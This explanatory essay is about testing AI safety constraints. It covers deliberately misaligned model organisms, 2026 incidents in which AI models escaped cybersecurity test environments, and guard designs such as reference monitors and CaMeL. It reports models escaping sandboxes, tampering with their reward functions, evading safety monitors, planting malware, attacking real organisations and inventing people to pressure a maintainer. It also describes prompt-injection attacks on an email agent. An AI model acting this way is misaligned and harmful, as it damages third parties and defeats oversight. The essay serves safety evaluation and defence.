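If the email agent runs on a deliberately misaligned model and still has a clean record, the model's good intentions can't be the explanation. But the record is evidence that the constraint works only if the model does harm when the constraint is off, is as capable as the deployed model, and attempts the kinds of harm that the constraint is meant to stop.

The harm rate with the constraint off has to come from the company's own tasks, because a model that blackmails executives might still pay invoices honestly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* points out that researchers must choose a set of prompts and a rule for recognising misbehaviour before they can measure how misaligned a model is. The deliberately misaligned models that Clymer, Yu and colleagues built behaved very differently when unobserved in some settings, but not in others.

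The test can also remove the flaw by accident. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that auditing methods that fine-tune an organism may erase the deception they are supposed to measure. A constraint doesn't usually change the model's weights, but it may come with changes to the prompt. Suppose the permission check comes with new instructions that replace the ones telling the model to commit fraud. The fraud stops because the instructions changed, but the company credits the check. Logging attempted fraud as well as losses would reveal the mistake, because the attempts would stop too.

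Capability is harder to match, because training a model organism often damages its capabilities. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, by the research group Arcadia Alignment, reports tests of several public sets of organisms. Most did well on a test of general knowledge but had become worse at following instructions and expressed less coherent preferences. One model's rate of properly formed reasoning fell from 100 to 56 per cent. A developer of that model replied that the team had deliberately trained it without reasoning, which probably explained the drop. Another commenter thought much of the other damage was small, or expected in models trained to be poetic or flattering. These objections are fair, and the damage is probably less general than the title implies, but testers still have to check for it.

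Few researchers have thoroughly tested the general abilities of deliberately misaligned models. *How to train your model organism* surveys eleven earlier projects and finds that all of them reported how often the planted behaviour appeared. Only four explicitly reported testing the model's general knowledge, and none fully reported its ability to hold an ordinary conversation.

Even those measures would not be enough for the email agent, which carries out long tasks with software tools. A better test would give the organism and the original model the same honest work, such as matching a month of invoices to deliveries. If the original completed 90 per cent of the difficult jobs and the organism only 60, the permission check might have performed well because the organism was less capable.

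The range of harms matters just as much. In the two-by-two table, the check cut the misaligned model's harm rate from 40 to 0.5 per cent, a sufficiency of about 0.99. Suppose that model always tried to pay unknown accounts. Now take an equally dishonest model that makes a quarter of its attempts by editing an approved supplier's bank details, through the tool that bypasses the check. Those attempts succeed in 10 per cent of all runs, and the rest add about 0.4 per cent:

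sufficiency = (40 − 10.4) / 40 ≈ 0.74

The constraint and the overall rate of dishonesty are the same in both cases. The first organism gave a better result only because it never used the route the check does not cover.

A varied set of organisms reduces this problem. Clymer compares it to a vaccine trial, in which results from thousands of different people are more convincing than results from one person chosen for resembling the patient. Clymer wanted hundreds of organisms, ideally thousands, for detecting deception, but the argument applies equally to constraints. Fifty organisms that all learned fraud from the same examples would show little more than one would, because they would probably all try the same thing.

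### The model trained in 80 environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a more realistic model organism. After a series of incidents in which AI models attacked real systems during tests, the company suspected that cheating in training had contributed. To investigate, it trained an Opus-class model, comparable to one of its larger commercial models, on 80 reinforcement-learning environments in which it could cheat.

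All 80 were real environments in which either a model had cheated during an actual training run or a quality review had found that cheating was possible. Ordinary training also contains such environments, though in a much lower concentration than the organism received. When Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments for about a month that spring, it flagged over 10 per cent of those in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

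The researchers then placed the organism in simulated scenarios that drew on two real cases. In one, the UK AI Security Institute had seen a Claude model take unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity testing. The other involved models from OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Another language model generated the result of every action, so the organism never touched a real system.

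The organism tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated infrastructure inside and outside the company. It would also tamper with its own reward function, the program that scored it, and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task.

Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on a version of the model from before the cheating training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is the most useful because the two models differ only in the extra training, so that training probably caused the difference in behaviour. However, Anthropic's post gives no rates, and "the same degree" does not rule out some misbehaviour by the other models.

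The sandbox in this experiment was simulated, and the organism counted as having escaped if the model running the simulation wrote that it had. The experiment therefore measured what the organism would attempt, not what a real sandbox could stop. It does show that the organism could serve as a positive control in a test of a real sandbox. An engineer could put the organism in the sandbox, seal both inside a second barrier, and count how often the organism got out of the sandbox.

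This organism would be less suitable for testing the email agent, because it does harm to score well on tasks. It might approve a forged invoice to get a job marked as finished, but it would have little reason to divert money to a stranger's account. If it never tried to, the company would learn nothing about whether its check could stop embezzlement.

### Unnatural models and what a constraint can see

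The most detailed criticism of model organisms concerns their use in interpretability research. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues built 61 organisms from two small language models. Each had one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.

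They used seven training techniques. Six added the quirk to a finished model, using example conversations, invented documents or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, which was more realistic, put the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages. For each quirk, they adjusted the training until all the versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with four tools that read a model's internal activity.

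How well the tools worked depended strongly on the training technique, and the ranking of the techniques changed from one quirk to another. Retraining one set of organisms on the same data in a different order made little difference, so the variation was probably not just noise. The more realistic technique often produced the hardest organisms to interpret.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models to imitate the organisms' answers. The imitators displayed the quirk at a similar rate to the originals, but one tool, a language model that describes another model's internal activity, identified it 41.1 per cent of the time in the originals and only 16.3 per cent in the imitators. A tool that finds a flaw in one model may therefore miss the same flaw in another that behaves almost identically.

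*How to train your model organism* proposes that a good model organism should show the planted behaviour when it is supposed to, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce reasoning and internal activity that look natural compared with the original's. In one public set of organisms that made decisions about buying cars, conversation quality had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original's, and the naturalness of the reasoning to 46.7 per cent. Retraining with pairs of better and worse answers repaired much of the damage.

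The paper also recommends blending an organism's weights with the original model's. When the original made up a fifth of the blend, one organism with a planted bias about patients' ages still showed the bias about as often as before, while its other qualities moved back towards normal.

How far this criticism applies to a test of a constraint depends on what information the constraint uses. The email agent's $2,000 card limit responds only to payments, so two models that request the same payments will have the same ones refused, even if one model has very strange internals. The organisms in the *Lottery* experiment were hard to compare for interpretability because similar behaviour came from different internals, but a constraint that responds only to behaviour would affect them alike. In a test of such a constraint, the organism's capability and range of behaviour matter far more than whether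 its internals are natural.

The criticism applies much more strongly to a monitor that reads the model's text. Arcadia Alignment examined organisms that had learned their flaws from invented documents about a fictional AI system, PRISM-4. In 15.2 per cent of 18,584 answers, the models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer, often when the question had nothing to do with AI. A monitor might catch such an organism because it mentions PRISM-4 while planning a fraud. A model that had become dishonest in some other way would not mention PRISM-4, so the monitor's real success rate could be much lower than its rate in the test.

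The same applies to monitors that read a model's reasoning before it acts. If training has made the organism's reasoning look odd, the monitor may be detecting the oddness rather than the intention to steal. Testers can check by running the monitor on a second organism, trained in the same style but to have a harmless quirk. If the monitor flags both, its success against the dishonest one is weak evidence that it can detect fraud.

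### Models that hold back

A naturally misaligned model could be subtler than any model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling data. Mislabelled data or a small error in a program may look like an ordinary mistake, whereas a payment to an unknown account is easy to recognise. A check tested on a model trained to steal blatantly would therefore look better than it is.

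Ordinary training might even favour subtlety. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns rewards for completing tasks and pays a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that breaking the rule earns 10 extra points, the penalty is 50, and the monitor catches one violation in ten. The expected gain is then

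10 − (0.1 × 50) = 5 points

Training would favour breaking the rule, increasingly so as the agent became better at avoiding detection. A model with this history has practised evading a monitor extensively, while a model organism that learned fraud from a few thousand written examples has had no such practice, even if it attempts fraud more often. Because of this risk, Anthropic modified the monitor in its training environments so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

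Baum also argues that a model that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow safety rules only during safety training. In July 2026 OpenAI described a related tendency, *reward-seeking*, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader could be a scoring program in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor in deployment. A reward-seeking model could behave well in a test and badly in use without any long-term plan to deceive.

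Testers have already missed real misalignment. Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in the summer's incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

Testing with deliberately misaligned models gives some protection against models that hold back. If such a model behaves well with the constraint off, testers will treat the result as a failed positive control, not as evidence of honesty. This protection is incomplete because the model might make crude attempts to misbehave during the test and save better ones for a setting that looks real.

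The constraint may also reduce the number of attempts. In the blackmail experiment, mentioning monitoring reduced the rate of attempts from 60 to 40 per cent. By the formula for sufficiency, the mention alone prevents a third of the harm, (60 − 40) / 60, although it blocked nothing. It would not reduce attempts by a model that treated the warning as false or had learned how often the monitor missed things. A company that wants credit for what its check can block should count only the attempts that the check refused.

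### Assuming the worst

Testers can reply that a model organism does not have to resemble a real model if it is worse than any real model would be. *Three types of model organism* separates worst-case organisms, which put an upper limit on how hard a safety problem is, from constructed ones, which should behave like the real thing. Arcadia Alignment accepts that severe organisms suit tests of safety measures because they give conservative estimates, while natural ones are better for understanding how a flaw arises. For the email agent, a tester would tell a highly capable model exactly how the check works and train it to steal as much as possible. Testers can also use human or automated attackers for this purpose.

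This is a good reply, and it may be enough for simple constraints. If the worst-case misaligned model cannot spend more than the card limit, a subtler model with no greater abilities shouldn't be able to either.

Tests with deliberately misaligned models are less convincing when people disagree about the worst case. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that models that seek reward are easier to defend against than "classic schemers", which share one long-term goal and need control of the world's resources to achieve it. Copies of a reward-seeking model generally don't share a goal. Suppose a company uses a second copy of its model to approve payments. Two schemers would have a reason to cover for each other, but two reward-seeking copies might not. A test with Anthropic's cheating model organism could therefore make this arrangement look safe even though it would fail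 against schemers.

Assuming the worst can also greatly overstate the risk. In the earlier example, treating every run as an attempted theft gave a cap of 500 losses in 40,000 runs. If the model attempted theft in only one run in 1,000, and the check stopped the same share of attempts, the expected number of losses would be 0.5. The company can use the lower figure only if it has evidence about its model's real behaviour, which worst-case testing was supposed to make unnecessary. Without that evidence, it may have to reject an adequate design or have a person read every outgoing email, which would leave the agent saving very little work.

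Testing the worst-case organism is also dangerous. To fill the bottom-left cell of the table, someone has to switch off the constraint, run a capable model that is trying to do harm, and rely on another barrier to keep the harm inside the test. After the July disclosures, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. That configuration was wrong in the incidents it reported that month.

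## What has happened when a constraint was missing?

Sometimes a constraint is missing because of a design decision or a configuration error rather than a planned test. Such an event is a *natural experiment*, which shows how a system behaves under a condition that researchers would otherwise have to create. The damage is real, but the evidence needs careful interpretation because nobody assigned the condition at random and often nobody was logging attempts.

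### The Therac radiation machines

The clearest case is forty years old and doesn't involve AI. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 were computer-controlled machines that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, they fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target between the beam and the patient. If the strong beam came on with the target out of place, the patient received a massive overdose.

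The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, circuits and mechanical devices outside the computer that kept the beam off when the machine was set up wrongly. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer dropped many of these and relied on software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. In two of them, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The screen showed the correction, but the software had not fully carried it out.

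Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had a Therac-20 that blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. This might happen three times a week and then not again for months. After the accidents in Tyler, Texas, Borger experimented with the console and found that certain ways of editing the settings caused the failures. The Therac-20 had the same software fault that had killed people in Tyler, but its interlocks kept the beam from coming on, so the fault only blew fuses.

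This is close to ideal evidence that the hardware interlock kept the Therac-20 safe. The machine had the same software fault, so better software cannot explain its safety. The students kept triggering the fault, and each blown fuse recorded a time the hardware had blocked it, so the safety cannot be explained by the fault rarely being triggered. At Tyler, the same fault occurred on a machine with no interlock to block it, which completes the comparison.

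The comparison is imperfect. The machines differed in other ways, including beam energy, and a separate software fault caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Borger could reproduce the fault with the same keystrokes, whereas a language model may act differently each time it is given the same input.

The Therac-20's clean record also made its software look safer than it was, because the interlocks had been hiding the software's faults. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that reused software is safe because people have used it extensively. A company would be making the same mistake if it took a year without incidents from its email agent as proof that the model was honest, and removed the permission check to save money.

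### Test environments left open to the internet

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the search found models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The search had missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further case of similar severity.

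The four incidents involved four models and seven runs. Each run was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve hidden data. One outside partner had built all the exercises, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The prompts set no limits on where the models could search and stated that the models had no internet access. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, but it had not removed the models' safety training.

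Claude Mythos 5, then one of the company's most capable models, published malicious software in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into another organisation's systems and stopped after recognising a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to quit an exercise that had become impossible, but the quit command did not work, and the model then entered a third party's machine.

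The open connection was clearly one cause, since none of these models had to defeat a barrier to get out. It is less clear whether the models' dispositions were also a cause. In July Anthropic attributed the incidents more to a faulty setup than to misaligned models. It thought the models had reasonably believed what the prompts told them. By September it had changed its view and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated.

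Much of the evidence came from replaying the transcripts. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion about 1 per cent of the time. Stronger hints that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but barely changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route.

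Anthropic also put other models in Mythos 5's place at the moment when it committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next step in about 23 per cent of replays, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in all of them. The constraint was still missing in every replay, so the comparison suggests that a different model would have prevented that harm, at least at that step. However, Opus 5 almost never held back at the corresponding moment in the research model's run.

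Harm therefore required both an open connection and a model that would use it. On 3 March, either of the email agent's safeguards was enough to prevent harm, so neither passed the but-for test. When both safeguards fail, both failures pass the test, because either safeguard would have prevented the harm. The same event can then be described as both an "operational failure" and an "alignment failure".

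Better instructions would probably have helped, but they would not have been an architectural constraint, because an instruction works only if the model follows it. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the named targets, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if the reminder was three turns old. The research model responded better when it had a command for ending a broken task without penalty. It gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

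### A connection left open on purpose, and a sandbox that failed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in late July, during an evaluation in which it deliberately gave models internet access. AISI wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do with these models, so it also had the developers' hacking classifiers turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

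In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code. This is the clearest example in the episode of a check preventing harm, though AISI had no part in designing that check. There is no similar evidence that AISI's own sandbox, which separated the agents from its internal systems, prevented harm, because AISI found no agent that had tried to break out of it.

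Seven models took part under the same conditions, which makes the incident more informative than a single transcript. Mythos 5 acted outside its remit in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. Those nine runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its remit in one of 35 runs. The other five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 7 per cent.

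AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

OpenAI's case, disclosed on 21 July, differs from both because its sandbox was in place and supposed to be sealed. Several of its models found a previously unknown flaw in the isolation, escaped, and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The programmer Willison (2026) describes the aim as getting the answers to the test. In the two-by-two table, this case belongs in the column with the constraint on, and the Anthropic and AISI incidents belong in the column with it off. A less capable model might have spent years in the same sandbox without finding the flaw, so whether a sandbox is sufficient depends on the model inside it and can change when a company upgrades that model.

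### Repeating the incidents in simulation

Seven runs are too few to give a reliable rate, so Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. Severely harmful actions included faking an identity, planting malicious software and breaking into a third party's system. An automated auditor was trying to draw out misbehaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce.

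AISI ran its own simulations, with 100 scenarios and eight models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Both studies find Mythos 5 much worse than its successors, but their rates for the successors differ by a factor of thirty or more. Part of the gap arises because faking an identity was enough to count in Anthropic's measure. A safety case would be weak if it quoted either study's figure as the definitive rate of harm when the constraint is missing.

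The models' reasons for stopping are as useful as the rates. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. If these reasons are accurate, removing the obstacles would make GPT-5.5 more dangerous but change Opus 5.5 little. However, the models' written reasoning may not reflect what drove their behaviour.

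The comparison is even harder to interpret because the models differed in how often their output questioned whether the scenario was real. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2 per cent of AISI's runs of Mythos 5, but far more often in runs of Anthropic's newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more readily than it would in reality, because in 89 per cent of runs its output stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

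Real incidents have some of the same difficulty, because Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation. AISI edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When AISI added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. If the model is this selective about concluding that victims are real, a disposition that depends on that conclusion gives little protection.

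### Which monitors would have caught the incidents?

Anthropic ran its safeguards over the transcripts of the first three incidents. The results for three of them were:

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers, share of turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier, share of actions refused | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor that reads reasoning | about 1% of actions | about 50% of actions during the attack | flagged the incident |

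The hacking classifiers would have ended every run, but they were reacting to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise. They would have ended an honest run too, which is why evaluators switch them off.

Auto mode, the permission check that Anthropic made the default in Claude Code, did not have this problem. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped two of the three attacks. In the research model's run, auto mode refused few actions, possibly because its instructions were to allow the intended parts of such exercises and the attack looked like one of them.

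A refusal rate doesn't measure the share of harm prevented, because a model can try again after a refusal. If every attempt had an independent 34 per cent chance of getting past the check, a model that tried three times would succeed at least once 71 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that refuses one action will usually refuse a similar one. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a refusal, but it made only simple changes, which were also refused. Auto mode also brings in the user after three refusals in a row, which may matter more than the refusal rate.

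The offline monitor reviews transcripts after the event, so it can raise an alarm but cannot block anything. It almost completely missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

This undermines a common calculation in arguments for layered safety. If a model's judgement fails in one case out of ten, and a monitor misses one bad action out of ten, both should fail together in one case out of a hundred. This result holds only if the failures are independent. A monitor that accepts the model's mistaken account of its situation fails in the same cases as the model, and the joint rate could be as high as one in ten. Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor isn't a complete remedy, because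 the monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not identified the harm in its written reasoning.

Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an escape from a sandbox, reliably catch these behaviours. It built the monitors after the incidents to catch this kind of failure, so detecting it in the same transcripts is a minimum requirement.

### Eleven months without a filter

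A missing constraint does not always lead to visible harm. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use disabled both their blocking and their logging on the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of the company's August 2026 risk report, gives figures of roughly 50,000 people with access and around 133 million exchanges.

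Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Staff read those 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

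If the review was right, something other than the filter kept these conversations safe. Most likely, nobody was trying to build a weapon. Suppose one person in a million would try, given the chance. The expected number among 50,000 people is then 0.05, which gives a 95 per cent chance that there are none. The number of people therefore matters much more than the number of exchanges, which was 133 million. The models' own refusals may also have helped, but with so few likely attempts, the episode provides little evidence about them.

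The filter was therefore hardly needed during those months. Removing it while there was almost nothing for it to stop doesn't show whether it would be enough when needed, so that remains unknown.

The review may also have missed harmful transcripts. By subtraction, 378 of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming. If the 30 that staff read were drawn from these, there could have been as many as 34 harmful transcripts among the 378 and still a 5 per cent chance that staff read none of them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's report concedes that a vendor could probably have hired a malicious person for a red-teaming role. That person could have hidden harmful transcripts among the red-teaming ones, which were the easiest to excuse.

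### Noticed cases and unusual tasks

People learn about most missing constraints because something went wrong, so it is easy to overestimate how often a missing constraint leads to harm. In its later review of internal evaluations, Anthropic found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. Any estimate of how often harm follows should count cases like these, but they seldom make the news.

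Harm can also go unnoticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions. The six runs found in its first search were about one in 23,500 of those searched. That search covered every run that might have had internet access, so the rate could be far higher among runs that had an open connection.

The tasks were unusual, too. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model is told to attack something, and Anthropic notes that such exercises favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Several of the exercises had also become impossible to solve as intended. An agent that pays invoices is not usually told to attack anything, and it can usually complete its tasks as intended. AISI likewise limits its conclusions to cybersecurity exercises.

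There is some evidence that the behaviour extends to ordinary work. Anthropic also simulated tasks in software, data engineering and machine learning that the model could finish only by probing or crossing the edge of its sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted a crossing in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. No model currently on sale carried out a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, but the model that Anthropic had trained to cheat in 80 environments carried it out in 38 per cent of runs. The harm that follows a missing constraint therefore depends heavily on the model and on whether its task can be finished honestly.

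### The constraint as designed and as deployed

Anthropic's test environments were supposed to have no internet access, and its contractor platforms were supposed to run models with biological filters. A test of either constraint as designed could have produced excellent results without showing that the constraint was missing in use.

The invented figures for the misaligned email agent show how much this matters. Its harm rate was 40 per cent with the check off and 0.5 per cent with it on. If a configuration error leaves the check off in 2 per cent of runs, the overall rate becomes

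(0.98 × 0.5%) + (0.02 × 40%) = 0.49% + 0.80% = 1.29%

Sufficiency falls only from about 0.99 to 0.97, but the harm rate more than doubles, and over 60 per cent of the harm now comes from the few runs without the check. A stricter check would not reduce the harm in those runs. For the ordinary model, whose rates were 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same error raises the overall rate only to 0.051 per cent. The best argument for wanting a well-behaved model behind a good constraint is that the model's behaviour matters most when the constraint is missing.

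Configuration errors also cluster in particular groups of runs. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from one partner's exercises, and a single setting removed the filters from whole platforms for eleven months. An average failure rate of 2 per cent may therefore mean that one customer or department has no protection.

The two organisations have drawn similar practical lessons. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. Anthropic asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the tested model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Checking whether a supposedly sealed environment can reach the internet requires no knowledge of the model's internals. That check would have exposed the error behind Anthropic's four incidents, but not the flaw in OpenAI's sandbox, which nobody knew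 about until a model used it.

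## Can a proof show that safety does not depend on the model?

Engineers can sometimes show that a safety property holds for every possible model without examining any of them. For example, if the email agent's only access to money is a card with a $2,000 monthly limit, it cannot spend more than that in a month, whatever model the company installs.

The claim has the form

for every model M, the system containing M has property P

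where P is "monthly spending never exceeds $2,000". This is the strongest kind of evidence that a design secures a property. If any model will do, the internals of the installed one cannot be what secures P. Tests on fifty model organisms would show only that the design held for fifty models on the tasks the testers chose. With a proof, sufficiency for this harm is 1, because no run with the constraint on can violate P.

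Such proofs often use induction on the length of a run. The system starts in a safe state. At each step the model may request anything, but a guard carries out the request only if the resulting state is also safe. No sequence of requests can therefore lead to an unsafe state, and the proof does not depend on why the model makes them. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses this argument for any finite run that an adversarial language model could produce.

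### Three requirements for the guard

The idea of a guard that makes no assumptions about the program it restrains is much older than language models. In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force considered computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might be malicious and able to run programs of their own. In the panel's report, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a reference monitor, which checks every access to data, devices or other programs against a list of what each user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

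- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it, so no access goes around it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The induction fails if the model can alter the guard, because the guard at step 50 may not be the one that engineers analysed. It also fails if an action can bypass the guard, because an unchecked action can make the system unsafe. Finally, it fails if the guard is too large to analyse, because nobody knows whether it refuses every unsafe request.

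Anderson used the requirements to explain why a Honeywell operating system of the time was insecure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check for most of the operating system, which also acted on users' behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the guard didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. The email agent's permission check breaks the rule against bypasses, since the tool for editing suppliers' bank details does not go through it.

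Many current agents also fall short of the three requirements. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, conclude that rules written into a model's prompt meet none of them. They also tested three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that access checks were inside individual tools, so one tool could make a file change that another had refused. A large model used as a monitor is too opaque to analyse completely.

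### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

A spending cap is easy to enforce because it concerns a single number. It is harder to guarantee that text in an email cannot make the agent pay the wrong person. Language models receive instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a model may follow instructions hidden in an email it was only supposed to read. This is called *prompt injection*.

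CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is designed to limit the damage even if the model falls for the hidden text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that it treats the model as a black box, so it can offer protection when nobody has access to the internals. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, with two models and an ordinary program between them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

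1. A "privileged" model receives the user's trusted request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from an untrusted document, the interpreter passes the document to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or an amount.
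4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose an employee asks the email agent to pay this month's invoice from a supplier called Brook Paper. Before the invoice is opened, the privileged model writes a plan to find the email, have the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and send the payment. An attacker has planted instructions in the invoice to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address and to pay a different account.

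The instruction to forward the mailbox has no effect because the plan contains no forwarding step and the privileged model never reads the invoice. The quarantined model may follow the planted text completely, but it can only return an amount and an account number.

The false account number gets as far as the payment tool, because the quarantined model returns it and the plan passes it on. But the number's tag records that it came from an email. The policy requires recipients to come from the user or the company's supplier list, so it blocks the payment.

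If the attacker had changed only the amount, from $380 to $480, whether the payment went through would depend on the policy. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample policies forbids payments in which either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. It would block the inflated payment, but also payment of every honest invoice whose amount arrives by email. The payment tool in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) would pay the $480, because it accepts an amount from any source as long as the recipient is trusted and is allowed to know the amount.

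Planted text can also influence which part of an existing plan runs. If the plan pays invoices under $500 and holds the rest for approval, an email that misstates the amount can determine which happens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering" and does not count it as a breach, because the text cannot add a step to the plan.

The design makes agents less useful, partly because the privileged model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Adding policies can lower the completion rate further. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each, GPT-5.2 completed 66.7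 per cent with the policies off and 37.5 per cent with them on. Sixteen tasks are too few to measure the loss precisely, but a large loss is plausible because some of these tasks require the agent to act on information that the policies treat as untrusted.

CaMeL also had no proof that its tracking was correct, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in it. The interpreter marks a variable as depending on a secret only when the plan changes that variable, even though leaving it unchanged can reveal the secret too. The tracking doesn't cover the loop that retries failed plans, so information can leak over repeated attempts.

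### Noninterference and the LLMbda calculus

To prove that tracking has no such gaps, researchers must first state exactly what it should achieve. The usual standard is *noninterference*, the property that data of one kind cannot influence outputs of another. Suppose two runs differ only in their untrusted data. In one, Brook Paper's email contains an honest invoice, and in the other it contains planted text. If the trusted outputs are the same for every such pair, the untrusted data has no influence on them. The same definition applies to secrets, except that the two runs differ only in the secret and the comparison is of what an outsider can observe.

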